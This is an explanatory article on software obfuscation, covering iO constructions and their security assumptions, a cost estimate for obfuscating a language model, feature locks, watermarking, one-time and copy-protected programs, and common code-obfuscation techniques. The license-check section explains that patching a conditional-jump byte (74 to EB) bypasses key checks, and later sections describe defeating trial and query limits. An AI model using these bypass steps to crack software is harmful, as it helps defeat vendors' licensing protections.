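Three cards in the order ABC are enough to show how such a product can compute an AND gate. If the first input bit is 1, the first two cards swap places. Then, if the second bit is 1, the last two swap. Both steps are then repeated. When both bits are 1, the order goes from ABC through BAC, BCA and CBA to CAB. If either bit is 0, any swaps for the other bit undo each other, and the cards end up as ABC.

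With five cards, similar shuffles can handle any circuit. A 5×5 matrix represents each shuffle, and multiplying the matrices carries out the shuffles in order. Each level of gates makes the sequence up to four times as long, so ten levels need about a million matrices and a hundred levels about 10^60. The method is therefore practical only for shallow circuits.

To hide the shuffles, the obfuscator inserts a random matrix R and its inverse between neighboring matrices, so that M₁ · M₂ becomes (M₁R) · (R⁻¹M₂). Each matrix on its own now looks random, and the random parts cancel in the full product. The order in which the steps read the input could still reveal something about the circuit. *Idea: Benchmarking Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2015) explains that the candidate therefore uses a universal circuit, which takes the description of any circuit of a certain size as an extra input.

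Alice could still cheat by using the matrix for 1 in the first step and the matrix for 0 in the third, although both steps read the same bit. In the card example this gives BAC, an order that no real input produces. To prevent this, the obfuscator adds more random factors that cancel only for consistent choices, and it encodes every number with a multilinear map. Such a map should let anyone add encoded numbers, multiply them up to a fixed number of times, and test whether the final result is zero, but do nothing else with them.

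### From shallow circuits to all circuits

Garg and his co-authors extended the method to deep circuits by obfuscating only a small helper program. As with compute-and-compare programs, the vendor publishes the circuit in encrypted form. Alice uses it to compute an encrypted result, along with a short proof that she computed it correctly. The helper contains the decryption key and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid. Checking the proof and decrypting the result both fit into a shallow circuit, however deep the original was.

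Without the proof, Alice could use the helper to decrypt the circuit itself. The vendor also has to encrypt the circuit twice, under two keys, because iO doesn't guarantee that a key inside the helper stays hidden. A valid proof guarantees that both encrypted results contain the same answer, so the helper computes the same function whichever key it uses, and iO hides which key that is. The security proof can therefore switch the helper's key and replace whichever copy of the circuit the helper can't decrypt.

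### What the zero test leaks

Mahmoody and colleagues (2015) note in *Lower Bounds on Assumptions behind Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that the security proofs for this candidate and its variants rely on multilinear maps and an idealized model of them. In that model, the zero test reveals only whether a hidden number is zero. Real candidates for such maps hide each number with noise, and their zero test checks whether a certain value is small. If the hidden number is zero, Alice sees that small value, which mixes the map's secrets. She can collect such values from many inputs, use them to set up equations, and sometimes solve for the secrets.

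Jain, Lin and Sahai, in their 2022 survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, describe repeated cycles of attacks and fixes. Many constructions had no security proof from a simple assumption, and others relied on assumptions proposed only for their own security proofs. Montgomery and Patranabis (2025), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Ring Key-Homomorphic Weak PRFs*, build iO from a multilinear map published in 2018 that, to their knowledge, nobody has successfully attacked. Because earlier maps were broken, seven years without a known attack is only modest evidence that this one is secure.

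Cryptographers also tried to build obfuscation with fewer multiplications. If g^a hides the number a, multiplying g^a by g^b gives g^(a+b), so anyone can add hidden numbers. In some groups, a pairing also lets anyone combine g^a and g^b into an element that hides ab, but that element can't go into another pairing. Cryptographers have used pairings for many years and trust them far more than multilinear maps. They got the number of multiplied factors down to three, one more than pairings allow, but the only candidates for three were the earlier multilinear maps, which had been broken.

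### iO from well-studied assumptions

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, needed only two. They first built functional encryption, in which someone who has the key for a function F and an encryption of x can compute F(x) but learns nothing else about x.

Earlier work had shown how to turn functional encryption into iO. The obfuscated program consists of a ciphertext containing the circuit C and an empty input, one key for each input bit, and a final key. To run C on 101, Alice applies the first key and gets two new ciphertexts, one for inputs that start with 0 and one for inputs that start with 1. She keeps the second and applies the next key to get ciphertexts for 10 and 11, and so on. Once she has a ciphertext that contains C and 101, the final key gives her C(101). C stays encrypted throughout. However, decrypting with any key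 except the last requires running the encryption algorithm inside the decryption, which is extremely slow.

The functional encryption scheme needs many random-looking numbers, which it must compute from a shorter hidden seed. Because it uses pairings, it can multiply hidden numbers only two at a time. Several earlier teams proposed new pseudorandom generators simple enough for this, but attackers broke some of them. Jain and colleagues instead start with a more conventional generator G that multiplies, for example, three seed values at a time.

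Their method makes most of the calculation public. They publish a matrix A and the vector b = sA + e + σ, where σ is the seed, s is a much shorter secret vector, and e is an error vector that is zero in most positions. Wherever e is zero, σ equals b − sA. Replacing σ with b − sA in a product of three seed values gives terms with up to three entries of s. If the encryptor precomputes all products of two entries of s, each term needs only one more multiplication. If s has 100 entries, there are 5,050 such products, far fewer than the number of entries in σ, which might be a million.

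Outputs that depend on a nonzero entry of e are wrong, but there are few of them, so the encryptor can send compact corrections. For example, suppose 10,000 outputs form a 100×100 table with five errors. Multiplying a 100×5 table by a 5×100 table can produce all the corrections. Together, the two tables have only 1,000 entries, and computing each correction again requires multiplying only two hidden numbers at a time.

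The published version of the construction needs four assumptions:

- Learning with errors (LWE): nobody can efficiently solve linear equations in which every right-hand side is off by a small random amount.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields: nobody can efficiently solve linear equations of which most are exactly right but a small random fraction are completely wrong.
- A local pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches n random bits to n^(1+τ) random-looking ones, for some constant τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.
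- Decision linear assumption (DLIN): in certain groups with a pairing, someone who sees g^x, g^y, g^(xr) and g^(ys) can't efficiently tell g^(r+s) from a random element.

Cryptographers had studied all four for reasons unrelated to iO. DLIN dates from 2004, and the study of random linear codes, which underlies LPN, goes back to the 1950s. The known attacks on LPN take roughly 2^100 steps when there are 10,000 unknowns and 1% of the equations are wrong.

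The proof needs a strong form of these assumptions, in which an attacker's chance of success is smaller than 2^(−k^ε) for some constant ε > 0, rather than just negligible. It needs the strong form because it handles the step from functional encryption to iO by changing the answers one input at a time.

Jain, Lin and Sahai later dropped the LWE assumption, and their survey lists only the other three. They think the question of whether iO is possible has been answered, at least until somebody settles whether P equals NP. That seems reasonable, since breaking iO would now require breaking an assumption that cryptographers use elsewhere.

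### Lattices instead of pairings

A large quantum computer would break this construction. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm can efficiently compute a from g^a, so Alice could read the numbers that the pairing group is supposed to hide. She could store an obfuscated program today and attack it once such a computer exists.

LWE seems to resist quantum computers, so the obvious alternative is to build iO from LWE and similar problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Several teams proposed such schemes in 2020, but each needed a new assumption beyond LWE. Gay and Pass, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Circular Security*, use two encryption schemes and encrypt each one's key under the other. They prove from LWE that one of the schemes stays secure when certain information about its randomness leaks, but they have to assume that it stays secure when Alice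 also sees the encrypted keys.

More recent schemes use an assumption called evasive LWE. Suppose S is a secret matrix, and B and P are two other matrices. Under this assumption, if SB and SP both look random after fresh noise is added to each, it is also safe to publish the noisy SB together with a small matrix K such that BK = P. Anyone can then multiply the noisy SB by K to get approximately SP. But the noise in the result is the old noise multiplied by K, not fresh noise, and as with multilinear maps, patterns in it can help an attacker.

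In 2025 two teams published attacks on versions of evasive LWE. In *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) says that the attacks affect the assumption as used in an earlier functional encryption scheme, and that rounding some values or choosing the pseudorandom function honestly prevents them. Suegami may be right, but multilinear maps went through similar cycles of attacks and fixes. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) write that all current lattice-based candidates for iO need new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be false.

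### From pseudorandom functions to every program

Some of the new lattice schemes can obfuscate only pseudorandom functions. Suegami's slides show how to extend them to any circuit C. The vendor obfuscates a program that computes C(x) ⊕ Hash(x), whose outputs look random because the hash masks them. The user runs the program, computes Hash(x) separately and XORs the two results to recover C(x).

The proof treats the hash function as a pseudorandom oracle, an imaginary public service built around an ordinary pseudorandom function f. Anyone can give it a key k and receive a random-looking handle. Anyone with a handle can submit it with an input x and receive f_k(x), but the handle doesn't reveal k. A program that contains k in encrypted form can therefore compute f_k(x) from the code of f, while Alice gets the same value from the oracle without learning k.

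In 2023 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and two co-authors used this model to build ideal obfuscation for all circuits from functional encryption. In the model, the obfuscated program reveals nothing beyond its answers to queries, as with VBB.

This doesn't contradict the 2001 theorem, because the obfuscated program has to call the oracle while it runs, and Hom can't process that call for Alice. The same is true of the imaginary ticket oracle of Barak and colleagues.

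Canetti, Kalai and Paneth had ruled out a similar way around the impossibility result using random oracles. They did so by shipping the program with a list of common oracle answers and making up the rest. Made-up answers would fail here because the encrypted key inside the program determines the right answer for every input, including those nobody has tried.

In practice, the vendor has to replace the oracle with a concrete hash function. The program is then all ordinary code, so the 2001 theorem applies again, and Alice can recover the source of any program in the unobfuscatable family. Ideal obfuscation therefore can't hold for every program after the replacement, though it might for a natural one, such as a program that signs certificates. Cryptographers accept the same kind of risk when they analyze a hash function as a random oracle, although here they know in advance that obfuscation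 fails for some programs.

Branco and colleagues prove in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that iO for all circuits can be built from LWE and a form of iO for pseudorandom functions, which they call average-case iO. The resulting iO resists quantum computers if LWE and average-case iO both do. This proof doesn't need an oracle, but both assumptions have to be secure in the same strong sense as in the construction of Jain, Lin and Sahai.

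Their other result needs only LWE and the pseudorandom oracle model, but it gives a much weaker obfuscator. Its running time may be as long as the full table of the program's outputs, and the obfuscated program only has to be somewhat shorter than that table. The table has about a million rows for a function with 20 input bits, which is manageable, but it is far too large to compute for one with 128. The proof also covers only attackers without a quantum computer. The reduction gives lattice researchers an easier goal, but nobody has yet reached it using LWE alone.

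### Six hours for four bits

The 2013 candidate was slow as well as insecure. *Idea* reports an implementation of it, measures how circuit size affects the obfuscated program, and concludes that the method was far from practical. Most of the work since then has been on security. The 2022 survey describes the construction from well-studied assumptions as "quite complex" and lists an implementable version as an open problem.

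Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, try to remove the slowest part, which runs the encryption algorithm inside a decryption for each input bit. Alice instead inserts her input into an encrypted calculation by multiplying a published vector by one of two matrices for each bit, much as she does with a compute-and-compare program.

Each multiplication also changes the secret behind the encryption, so no two inputs share a secret. If two inputs shared one, Alice could subtract their results, cancel the common part and work out the secret.

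Suegami and colleagues estimate that their replacement is at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster than the old step and takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total time to run an obfuscated program. The speedup is so large mostly because the old step was hopelessly slow. The underlying functional encryption is now the bottleneck, and they still call iO "far from practical". The security proof needs evasive LWE, a new assumption called all-product LWE, and the pseudorandom oracle model.

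Suegami and Bottazzi also work on Machina iO, which aims to make this approach usable. It is a project of PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge newsletter about an interview with the team, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50 GB file.

A function of four bits has only 16 possible inputs, so the vendor could publish a small table of its outputs instead of an obfuscated program. An obfuscator becomes useful only when there are too many possible inputs to list in a table.

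Even the 50 GB program is not a full implementation of the theory. Suegami lists several gaps:

- The prototype encrypts a key built into the program, not the whole circuit.
- Its encrypted calculation supports only linear operations.
- The team found that it couldn't prove the prototype's pseudorandom function secure.
- The hash step that extends the method to all circuits is missing.
- The parameters may be too small for security.

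Longer inputs are also hard because the security proof requires some parameters to grow on the order of 2^L for inputs of L bits, as Sora and Enrico explain in the project proposal *MachinaIO*. They plan to ignore this requirement until they build something for production, and they point out that smaller parameters don't automatically make an attack possible. But the proof doesn't cover a program obfuscated with those smaller parameters.

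PSE's roadmap, *Machina iO*, set a target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. It describes this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". In another version of the roadmap, a concrete estimate of the hardware costs and running time would also meet the target, without a working program.

There is no public sign that the team met the target. In May 2026 the roadmap was 10% complete. On August 25, PSE's blog listed only two posts about iO, and the more recent one, from May, announced a series on decryption keys for particular circuits. The quarter ended on September 30. PSE planned to present the result at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, so the team may still announce something there. EtherWorld's *Devcon 8 Comes to Mumbai* gives the conference dates as November 3–6.

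### How small can an obfuscated program be?

Better engineering might greatly reduce this overhead, but Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026) prove in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that it can't remove all of it. Unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, an efficient iO given a circuit with s gates and several outputs must sometimes add a number of gates proportional to s/log s.

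The theorem's requirement is mild. For a circuit with 10^13 gates, s/log₂ s is about 2.3 × 10^11, or 2.3% of s, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem does not specify. Lu and colleagues also cite a method whose output has length 2s + poly(n), where s is the length of the circuit's description and n is the length of its input. In theory, a large program therefore only has to double in size. In practice, the output's size depends mainly on the poly(n) term, which can be enormous even for small n.

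Their second theorem concerns programs that look things up in a large public file. Under the same assumption about NP, no efficient iO can obfuscate every such program while leaving the file as it is, if the size of the obfuscated program may not depend on the size of the file. This holds even if the obfuscator can read the whole file first. A company therefore can't rely on a general-purpose tool that obfuscates a short program for running a neural network and leaves the weights in a separate, readable file.

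### Keeping the key in a chip

Secure hardware makes the problem much easier. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) store a fixed-size secret key in a tamper-proof module and use it to run an obfuscated circuit. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that the kind of network used in many block ciphers has some widely studied but unproven properties. They demonstrate the method on C-17, a standard test circuit with six gates, and report very small overheads. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the first practical demonstration of iO.

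However, Alice no longer has the whole program. She can't copy the module or read its key, and the security depends on nobody opening it. That may be a sensible tradeoff for a vendor who can ship hardware with the software, but it doesn't help one who publishes a file for anyone to download.

### A rough estimate for a language model

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, a model with 7 billion parameters does about 7 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. One multiplication and addition might take 150 gates with very low-precision numbers and 1,500 with 16-bit numbers. A circuit that produces one token therefore needs about 10^12 to 10^13 gates.

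The C-17 circuit has six gates. The reports on Machina iO's 4-bit circuit give no gate count. Even if it had 1,000 gates, a high estimate for four input bits, the circuit for one token would be one billion to ten billion times larger. If time and storage grew in proportion to the number of gates, obfuscating the circuit for one token would take at least 680,000 years and 50 billion gigabytes of storage.

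The vendor could treat the model as a program with loops instead of one enormous circuit. As Jain, Jin and colleagues note in *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, the size of the obfuscated program then depends on the length of the input but not on the running time. The program would still have to contain the parameters, which take up 14 GB at 16 bits each, and Alice's computer would still have to carry out every step.

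With the method of Garg and his co-authors, the model would run under homomorphic encryption, and the vendor would obfuscate only the helper that checks a proof and decrypts the result. If each encrypted gate took a millisecond, one token would take between 32 and 320 years on a single processor core, or between 17 minutes and three hours if the work were spread over a million cores. Alice would also have to produce the proof. According to Sora and Enrico, suitable lattice-based proofs are more than 10 kilobytes long, so the helper would need at least 80,000 input bits, compared with the four that now take six hours.

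## Can a restriction be built into a program so that its holder cannot remove it?

A simple license check compares the key a customer types with the one the vendor issued, then jumps either to the main program or to an error message. On an ordinary PC processor, the short "jump if equal" instruction starts with the byte 74 in hexadecimal, and the short "always jump" instruction starts with EB. An attacker who finds the first instruction and changes the 74 to EB gets a program that accepts every key, without having a valid key or knowing how the vendor makes them.

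Obfuscating only the comparison that checks the key doesn't help. A compute-and-compare obfuscation could hide the valid key completely, but an attacker could still edit the jump after the comparison so that the main program runs without the key. As Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum note in *One-Time Programs* (2008), people can copy, analyze, modify and run software however they like. To do better, the vendor has to obfuscate the check together with everything it guards. No obfuscator can do this for a large program today, and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is still too slow.

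### A program that never had the feature

A vendor might want to give away a free edition of its photo editor without the noise filter, which took years to develop. Programmers could cut the filter out by hand, but they would have to trace all the code and data it shares with other features. It is much easier to add one line that returns an error whenever a user asks for the filter, and then apply iO to the whole program.

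The edition with the extra line computes the same function as the edition the programmers would have cut by hand. If both are the same size, the definition of Barak and colleagues guarantees that nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Suppose Alice had a method that extracts a working noise filter from the first edition 60% of the time. Anyone could then build a test that runs her method on an obfuscated program, tries the result on a few noisy photos, and outputs 1 if it works. The test must also output 1 about 60% of the time for the hand-cut edition. But that edition contains no filter, so Alice's method would have to create one from scratch, in which case the filter was not much of a secret.

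The same reasoning shows that editing the obfuscated code can't switch the filter back on, because a successful edit would also be a way to obtain a working filter from that code. The vendor doesn't have to write the hand-cut edition, because the argument only requires that such a program exist.

The argument works only if the two editions give the same output on every input, including damaged files and odd combinations of settings. Suppose the editor also applies the filter automatically when it opens an old scanner format. The extra line blocks only the menu command, so a program without the filter would give different output for those files, and the argument would no longer apply.

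The size condition is easier to meet. If the edition with the extra line has 10 million gates and the hand-cut one would have 9 million, the vendor doesn't have to do anything, because we can imagine the hand-cut edition with a million idle gates added. If cutting out shared code somehow made the program grow to 12 million gates, the vendor would have to add 2 million idle gates to the edition with the extra line before obfuscating it.

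Even then, the filter hides the disabled feature only as well as removing its code by hand would. That guarantee is weak when the remaining features use the same secret. For example, suppose a vendor disables decryption in a program that encrypts and decrypts files with a built-in key. Every program that still encrypts in the same way depends on that key, and a user who can extract it can write the decryption routine.

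### A feature behind a password

If a vendor disables a filter by adding a line that always returns an error, nobody can switch the filter back on, including the vendor. A vendor who wants to sell the filter later could build in a password instead.

Let p be a random 128-bit password and G a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256. The vendor computes v = G(p) and stores v, but not p, in the program. When a user enters a password x, the program runs the filter if G(x) = v and returns an error otherwise. The vendor applies iO to the whole program.

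The security proof reuses two steps from the proof for published encryption programs, which Zhandry and Tran (2016) present in *Notes for Lecture 4*:

1. Replace v with a truly random 256-bit string. The program contains v but not p, so anyone who noticed the change could tell the output of G from a random string.
2. Delete the filter. The random string is almost certainly not an output of G, so no password passes the test anymore and the filter is dead code. Deleting it and padding the program to its old size doesn't change what the program computes, so iO hides the deletion.

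To illustrate the second step, suppose a toy generator stretches two-bit passwords to four bits, turning 00, 01, 10 and 11 into 0110, 1011, 0001 and 1100. If the password is 10, the program stores 0001. If the vendor stores 0111 instead, none of the four passwords works. A random four-bit string has a one in four chance of matching one of the generator's outputs, so the real generator needs a much longer output.

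So without p, Alice can't tell the locked edition from one that never contained the filter. She can't extract the filter or edit out the lock, for the same reason as before.

Lecture notes from Brown University describe how to turn the lock into public-key encryption. The recipient keeps a password p secret and publishes v = G(p), and the sender obfuscates a program that outputs the message to anyone who enters an x with G(x) = v. A vendor could use this to lock a feature for one customer without learning the password, since the customer can choose p and send only v.

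### What ordinary encryption already does

The vendor can get nearly the same protection with ordinary encryption. They put the filter in a separate file, encrypt the file under p, ship it with the free edition, and send p to customers who pay. Editing the free edition will not decrypt the file. Unlike iO, this is practical today, since an ordinary computer can decrypt a 100-megabyte file in about a second or less.

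The encrypted file shows that a locked part may exist and roughly how long it is. But the vendor can ship a file of random bytes with editions that have no locked part, and nobody without the key could tell the two files apart.

Neither method stops a customer who has p from sharing the filter. With encryption, she gets the filter's code and can give it to anyone. With iO, she can write a small program that enters p automatically and give it away with her copy. Obfuscation may still make it harder for her to understand how the filter works, which encryption doesn't do, because encrypted code has to be decrypted before an ordinary processor can run it.

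Barak's email program needs this kind of protection. It has to use his decryption key on every email his colleague tests, so the key can't be locked away from her, and it isn't dead code. Barak explains that iO doesn't obviously protect the key, because showing that it does would require an equivalent program that doesn't reveal the key, and anyone who knew such a program could have used it instead.

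Changing the encryption gets around this. According to Barak, the team that published the first iO candidate in 2013 also used iO to build functional encryption. With such a scheme, Barak could give his colleague a key for one function, which outputs an email if it contains "Foosball table" and a refusal otherwise. She can copy and edit this key, but it doesn't contain what she would need to read his other emails. His correspondents would have to use the new scheme, so this doesn't help with emails they have already sent him under an older one.

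Some restrictions of this kind need no obfuscation. Suppose a broadcaster encrypts each day's broadcast under a different key, computed from the day's number with the tree that cryptographers use for puncturing. Nine bits are enough to number every day of the year. A subscriber who receives the string for the branch 0101 can compute the keys for days 160 to 191, but no others. There is no check for her to remove, because the broadcaster never gave her the information she would need to compute the key for day 192.

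### Marking copies

The subscriber can still share her string, and the customer with the noise filter can still share her password. A vendor who can't prevent this might want to know who did it. Software watermarking puts a mark, such as the customer's name, into each copy. It faces the same difficulty as a restriction, because the holder wants to remove the mark and keep the rest of the program.

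Barak and colleagues tried to define a mark that survives every edit that preserves the program's function. They had to allow for functions that can be learned from queries, since anyone who can query such a function can write a new, unmarked program for it. Their definition therefore compares Alice, who has the marked code, with Sam, who can only query it. It requires that Alice's chance of producing an unmarked program for the same function be at most negligibly higher than Sam's chance of producing any program for it.

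No efficient scheme can meet this definition. If the vendor marks a program from the unobfuscatable family, Alice can recover the original source from the marked copy. The original almost certainly carries no mark, since a scheme that found marks in ordinary programs would be useless. Sam can't write an equivalent program. Barak and colleagues then weakened the definition to require only that removal sometimes fail on at least one program. Even this weaker definition cannot be met if efficient iO exists, because iO removes any mark that leaves the function unchanged.

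A mark that changes the program's answer on one secret input avoids this problem, but a thief willing to sell a program that fails on half of all inputs has an even chance of destroying the mark. *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities* (Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2015) gives a much stronger scheme for pseudorandom functions, in which nobody can remove the mark and still have a program that gives the right answer on even a small fraction of inputs.

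A mark can survive heavy damage to a program if it affects many inputs that the program's holder can't distinguish from ordinary ones. Suppose the holder damages her copy until it is right on only 1% of inputs. It should then still give the marked answer on about 1% of the marked inputs. If the vendor tests 10,000 of them, that is around 100 marked answers, while an unrelated program with 128-bit outputs will almost certainly give none.

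According to *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* (Liu and Zhandry, 2024), provably secure watermarking so far seems limited to cryptographic programs, such as those that compute pseudorandom functions, sign messages or decrypt. A watermark also doesn't stop anyone from running a stolen copy. It helps only if the vendor obtains the copy and can act against the customer the mark identifies.

### What a perfect black box still allows

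Even if VBB obfuscation perfectly protects a vendor's program, Alice can still make as many queries as she likes, and she controls everything outside it.

A thirty-day trial, for example, has to get the date from outside the program. If it reads the computer's clock, Alice can set the clock back. If it requires a date signed by the vendor's server, she can save the server's message from the first day and supply it every time. The program could require the server to also sign a fresh random number, but the program gets its random numbers from Alice's machine. She can restore an earlier copy of the program, make it generate the same number again, and replay the server's old reply.

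The holder can also get around a limit on each run. If a translation program accepts at most 100 words at a time, a short script can feed it an 80,000-word novel in 800 pieces. Barak suggests obfuscated agents that could bid in auctions for their owners. An auctioneer who holds such an agent could run it against invented bids and use the halving method to find its secret bidding limit.

Permitted answers can also reveal information the program is meant to withhold. Suppose a payroll program gives average salaries for groups of at least ten people, but never an individual salary. If ten people earn $60,000 on average and the average rises to $62,000 when an eleventh joins the group, the eleventh earns $82,000. The vendor could make the program reject a question that overlaps too much with an earlier one. But then the program has to keep a record of the earlier question, and Alice can go back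 to a copy without that record.

A vendor who discovers such a flaw after release can publish a corrected version, but Alice can keep the old one. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that cryptographic abilities are similarly hard to lend or revoke once somebody has the code. If an executive gives an assistant a program that signs contracts, she can't take back the copies when he leaves the company. She can tell other people to stop accepting signatures under the old key, but that restriction depends on them to enforce it.

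### Programs that run only once

The holder of ordinary software can reset any counter in it, so Goldwasser and colleagues combine software with a very simple piece of hardware to limit how many times a program can run.

The software part is a garbled circuit, a technique Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s. For each wire in the circuit, the vendor picks two random keys, one for the value 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a table with four encrypted entries in random order. For example, an AND gate might have input wires with the keys a₀, a₁ and b₀, b₁, and an output wire with the keys c₀ and c₁. The entry encrypted with a₁ and b₁ contains c₁, and the other three contain c₀. Someone who has a₁ and b₀ can open only one entry, which gives them c₀. They can use c₀ at the next gate, but they can't tell which value it stands for. The vendor reveals what the keys mean only at the last gates.

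If Alice had both keys for every input wire, she could run the circuit on any input as often as she liked. The vendor therefore puts each pair in a one-time memory, a device that also contains a single bit, initially 0. When Alice asks for one of the two keys, the device checks that its bit is 0, sets it to 1 and returns the key. After that it returns only errors, so Alice cannot get the other key. A program with a 128-bit input needs 128 of these devices.

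Yao's technique protects only against people who follow the instructions and look at what they receive. Alice might choose some of her input bits after experimenting with the keys for others, so Goldwasser and colleagues strengthened the technique. They prove that the strengthened version reveals nothing about the program beyond its output on one input, apart from limits such as those on its running time and memory use. The proof covers every program with a fixed input length and assumes only that one-way functions exist.

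One-time programs don't contradict the impossibility of VBB obfuscation. Alice's attack requires her to run her copy many times and give it its own code as input. She can run a one-time program only once, and part of it is hardware that she can't write down as code.

Vendors can allow more runs by supplying more one-time programs. Three programs allow three tries at a four-digit PIN, giving an attacker a 0.03% chance of guessing it. But for 1,000 runs with 128-bit inputs, this simple approach takes 128,000 devices.

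The hardware must prevent Alice from resetting the bit, although she may read it, and must not leak memory that the device never accesses. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that these requirements are much weaker than those for a fully shielded processor, which people had proposed around 1980. Such a processor decrypts and runs encrypted instructions and could easily keep a counter, but it uses its secret key at every step, so a leak at any step could expose the whole program.

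According to *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post with the same title as the 2008 paper, the hardware that the theory requires doesn't exist, which is probably why nobody uses one-time programs. The post describes an attempt to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services. Some of these devices protect a secret with a short PIN and count wrong guesses, so they already keep a record that Alice can't reset. A vendor who relies on them must also trust their manufacturer or operator.

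### Programs that nobody can copy

Quantum physics might replace the trusted hardware when the restriction is a limit on copying. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a vendor could encode a program in such a state and hope that only one person at a time can use it. Scott Aaronson proposed this in 2009 as quantum copy protection. The holder should be able to run the program any number of times, but no attacker should be able to split the state into two parts that can each run the program.

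This wouldn't replace one-time memories, because the holder can restore the state after each run. *Quantum one-time programs* (2012) extends one-time programs to quantum computations but still relies on these memory devices.

In *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020) show how to protect any program from copying if it can't be learned from queries and everyone can consult a suitable oracle. They suggest replacing the oracle with obfuscated code but have not proved this secure. For programs that a vendor can watermark, they also describe a weaker method that combines the mark with quantum money, which anyone can check but nobody can copy. A customer can still copy the program but can't make an extra copy that passes the vendor's check.

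Without an oracle, no method can protect every unlearnable program. Ananth and La Placa (2020) proved this in *Secure Software Leasing*, using a class of unlearnable functions analogous to the unobfuscatable family. Their proof assumes that LWE is hard and that quantum computers can compute on encrypted data, as summarized in *Quantum Key Leasing for PKE and FHE with a Classical Lessor* (2023). It also rules out a general method for software leasing, in which a customer returns the quantum program and the vendor checks that they can no longer run it. Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) showed in *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* that leasing is possible for some simple functions, including password checks and, with earlier work, compute-and-compare programs.

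*How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Coladangelo and Gunn, 2023) extends the idea of best-possible obfuscation to copy protection. It defines a version of iO for programs encoded in quantum states and shows that this protects each program against copying as well as any method could. But the paper's construction requires a quantum oracle.

Recent constructions need no oracle, but until 2026 their security proofs left out an important case. Suppose a television company gives each subscriber a quantum decryption key, and a pirate splits one key between two customers who then receive the same encrypted broadcast. Earlier proofs without an oracle covered two customers who receive independently encrypted messages, so they didn't rule out that both could watch the same broadcast. Behera, Cakan and Goyal solved this problem in August 2026 in *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement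 for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography*.

Behera and colleagues use quantum states that hold the answers to a huge number of yes-or-no questions. Someone with the intact state can measure the answer to any one question without damaging the state. In their security game, an attacker splits the state between two people who can't communicate. Both then get the same question, and they win only if both answer correctly. If one person keeps the whole state and the other tosses a coin, they win half the time. Behera and colleagues prove that no strategy does noticeably better. With 128 quantum bits, their formula limits the improvement to about 4 × 10^−20.

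They use this to build copy protection for decryption keys, password checks, compute-and-compare programs and all functions that a vendor can puncture. The proof for decryption keys assumes iO and one-way functions, and the other proofs assume iO and LWE. The iO must resist attackers with quantum computers, and so far the only candidates that might do so rely on newer assumptions. Customers would also need a quantum computer that can preserve the state for as long as they want to use the program.

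Copy protection limits only how many people can use the program at once. A customer with a single protected copy of the payroll program could still work out the eleventh salary.

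## What do the obfuscators in use today achieve?

Vendors who want to protect software now can't wait for quantum computers or iO, so they use obfuscators without a security proof. *Loki* (Schloegel, Blazytko et al., 2022), which presents an obfuscator of the same name, lists the typical uses: license checks, cryptographic authentication and the copy protection of most games. Snapchat obfuscates the code that builds requests to its servers, to keep competitors from sending such requests. Malware authors use the same techniques to hide what their programs do.

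### Five ways to make code hard to read

Suppose a shop waives the shipping fee if an order comes to more than $100:

```
total = price + shipping
if total > 100:
    total = total - shipping
print(total)
```

The simplest technique is renaming, which replaces meaningful names with meaningless ones:

```
a = b + c
if a > 100:
    a = a - c
print(a)
```

Nobody can recover the original names with certainty, because the obfuscated code doesn't contain them. But a reader who knows that the program comes from a shop might guess them.

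An opaque predicate is a condition whose outcome the obfuscator knows in advance and the reader has to work out. The obfuscator could add these lines before the last one:

```
if b * (b + 1) % 2 == 1:
    a = a * 7 - c
```

The second line never runs. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and never leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2. A reader who misses this has to analyze the fake calculation as if it could run.

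Control-flow flattening cuts the program into pieces and puts them all inside one loop, where a variable determines which piece runs next:

```
s = 4
while s != 0:
    if s == 1:
        a = a - c
        s = 3
    elif s == 2:
        s = 1 if a > 100 else 3
    elif s == 3:
        print(a)
        s = 0
    elif s == 4:
        a = b + c
        s = 2
```

A reader can no longer tell the order in which the pieces run from their order on the page. This is a serious obstacle when there are 400 pieces, though only a nuisance when there are four.

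Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions (MBA) combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on individual bits. For example, b + c always equals (b ^ c) + 2 * (b & c), where ^ adds the bits without carrying and & finds the positions that produce a carry. For 6 and 3 this gives 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. An obfuscator can replace b + c with the longer formula, then replace the plus sign in that formula in a similar way. In one of Schloegel and colleagues' experiments, up to 20 rounds of replacement turned simple operations such as x + y into formulas averaging 7,960 characters.

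The most elaborate technique translates the program into the instructions of an invented processor, and ships it with an interpreter that imitates this processor. Let a start out equal to b. The shop's program could then become the list 7, 3, 9, 1, with these meanings:

| Number | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Print a |
| 3 | Skip the next number unless a is greater than 100 |
| 7 | Add c to a |
| 9 | Subtract c from a |

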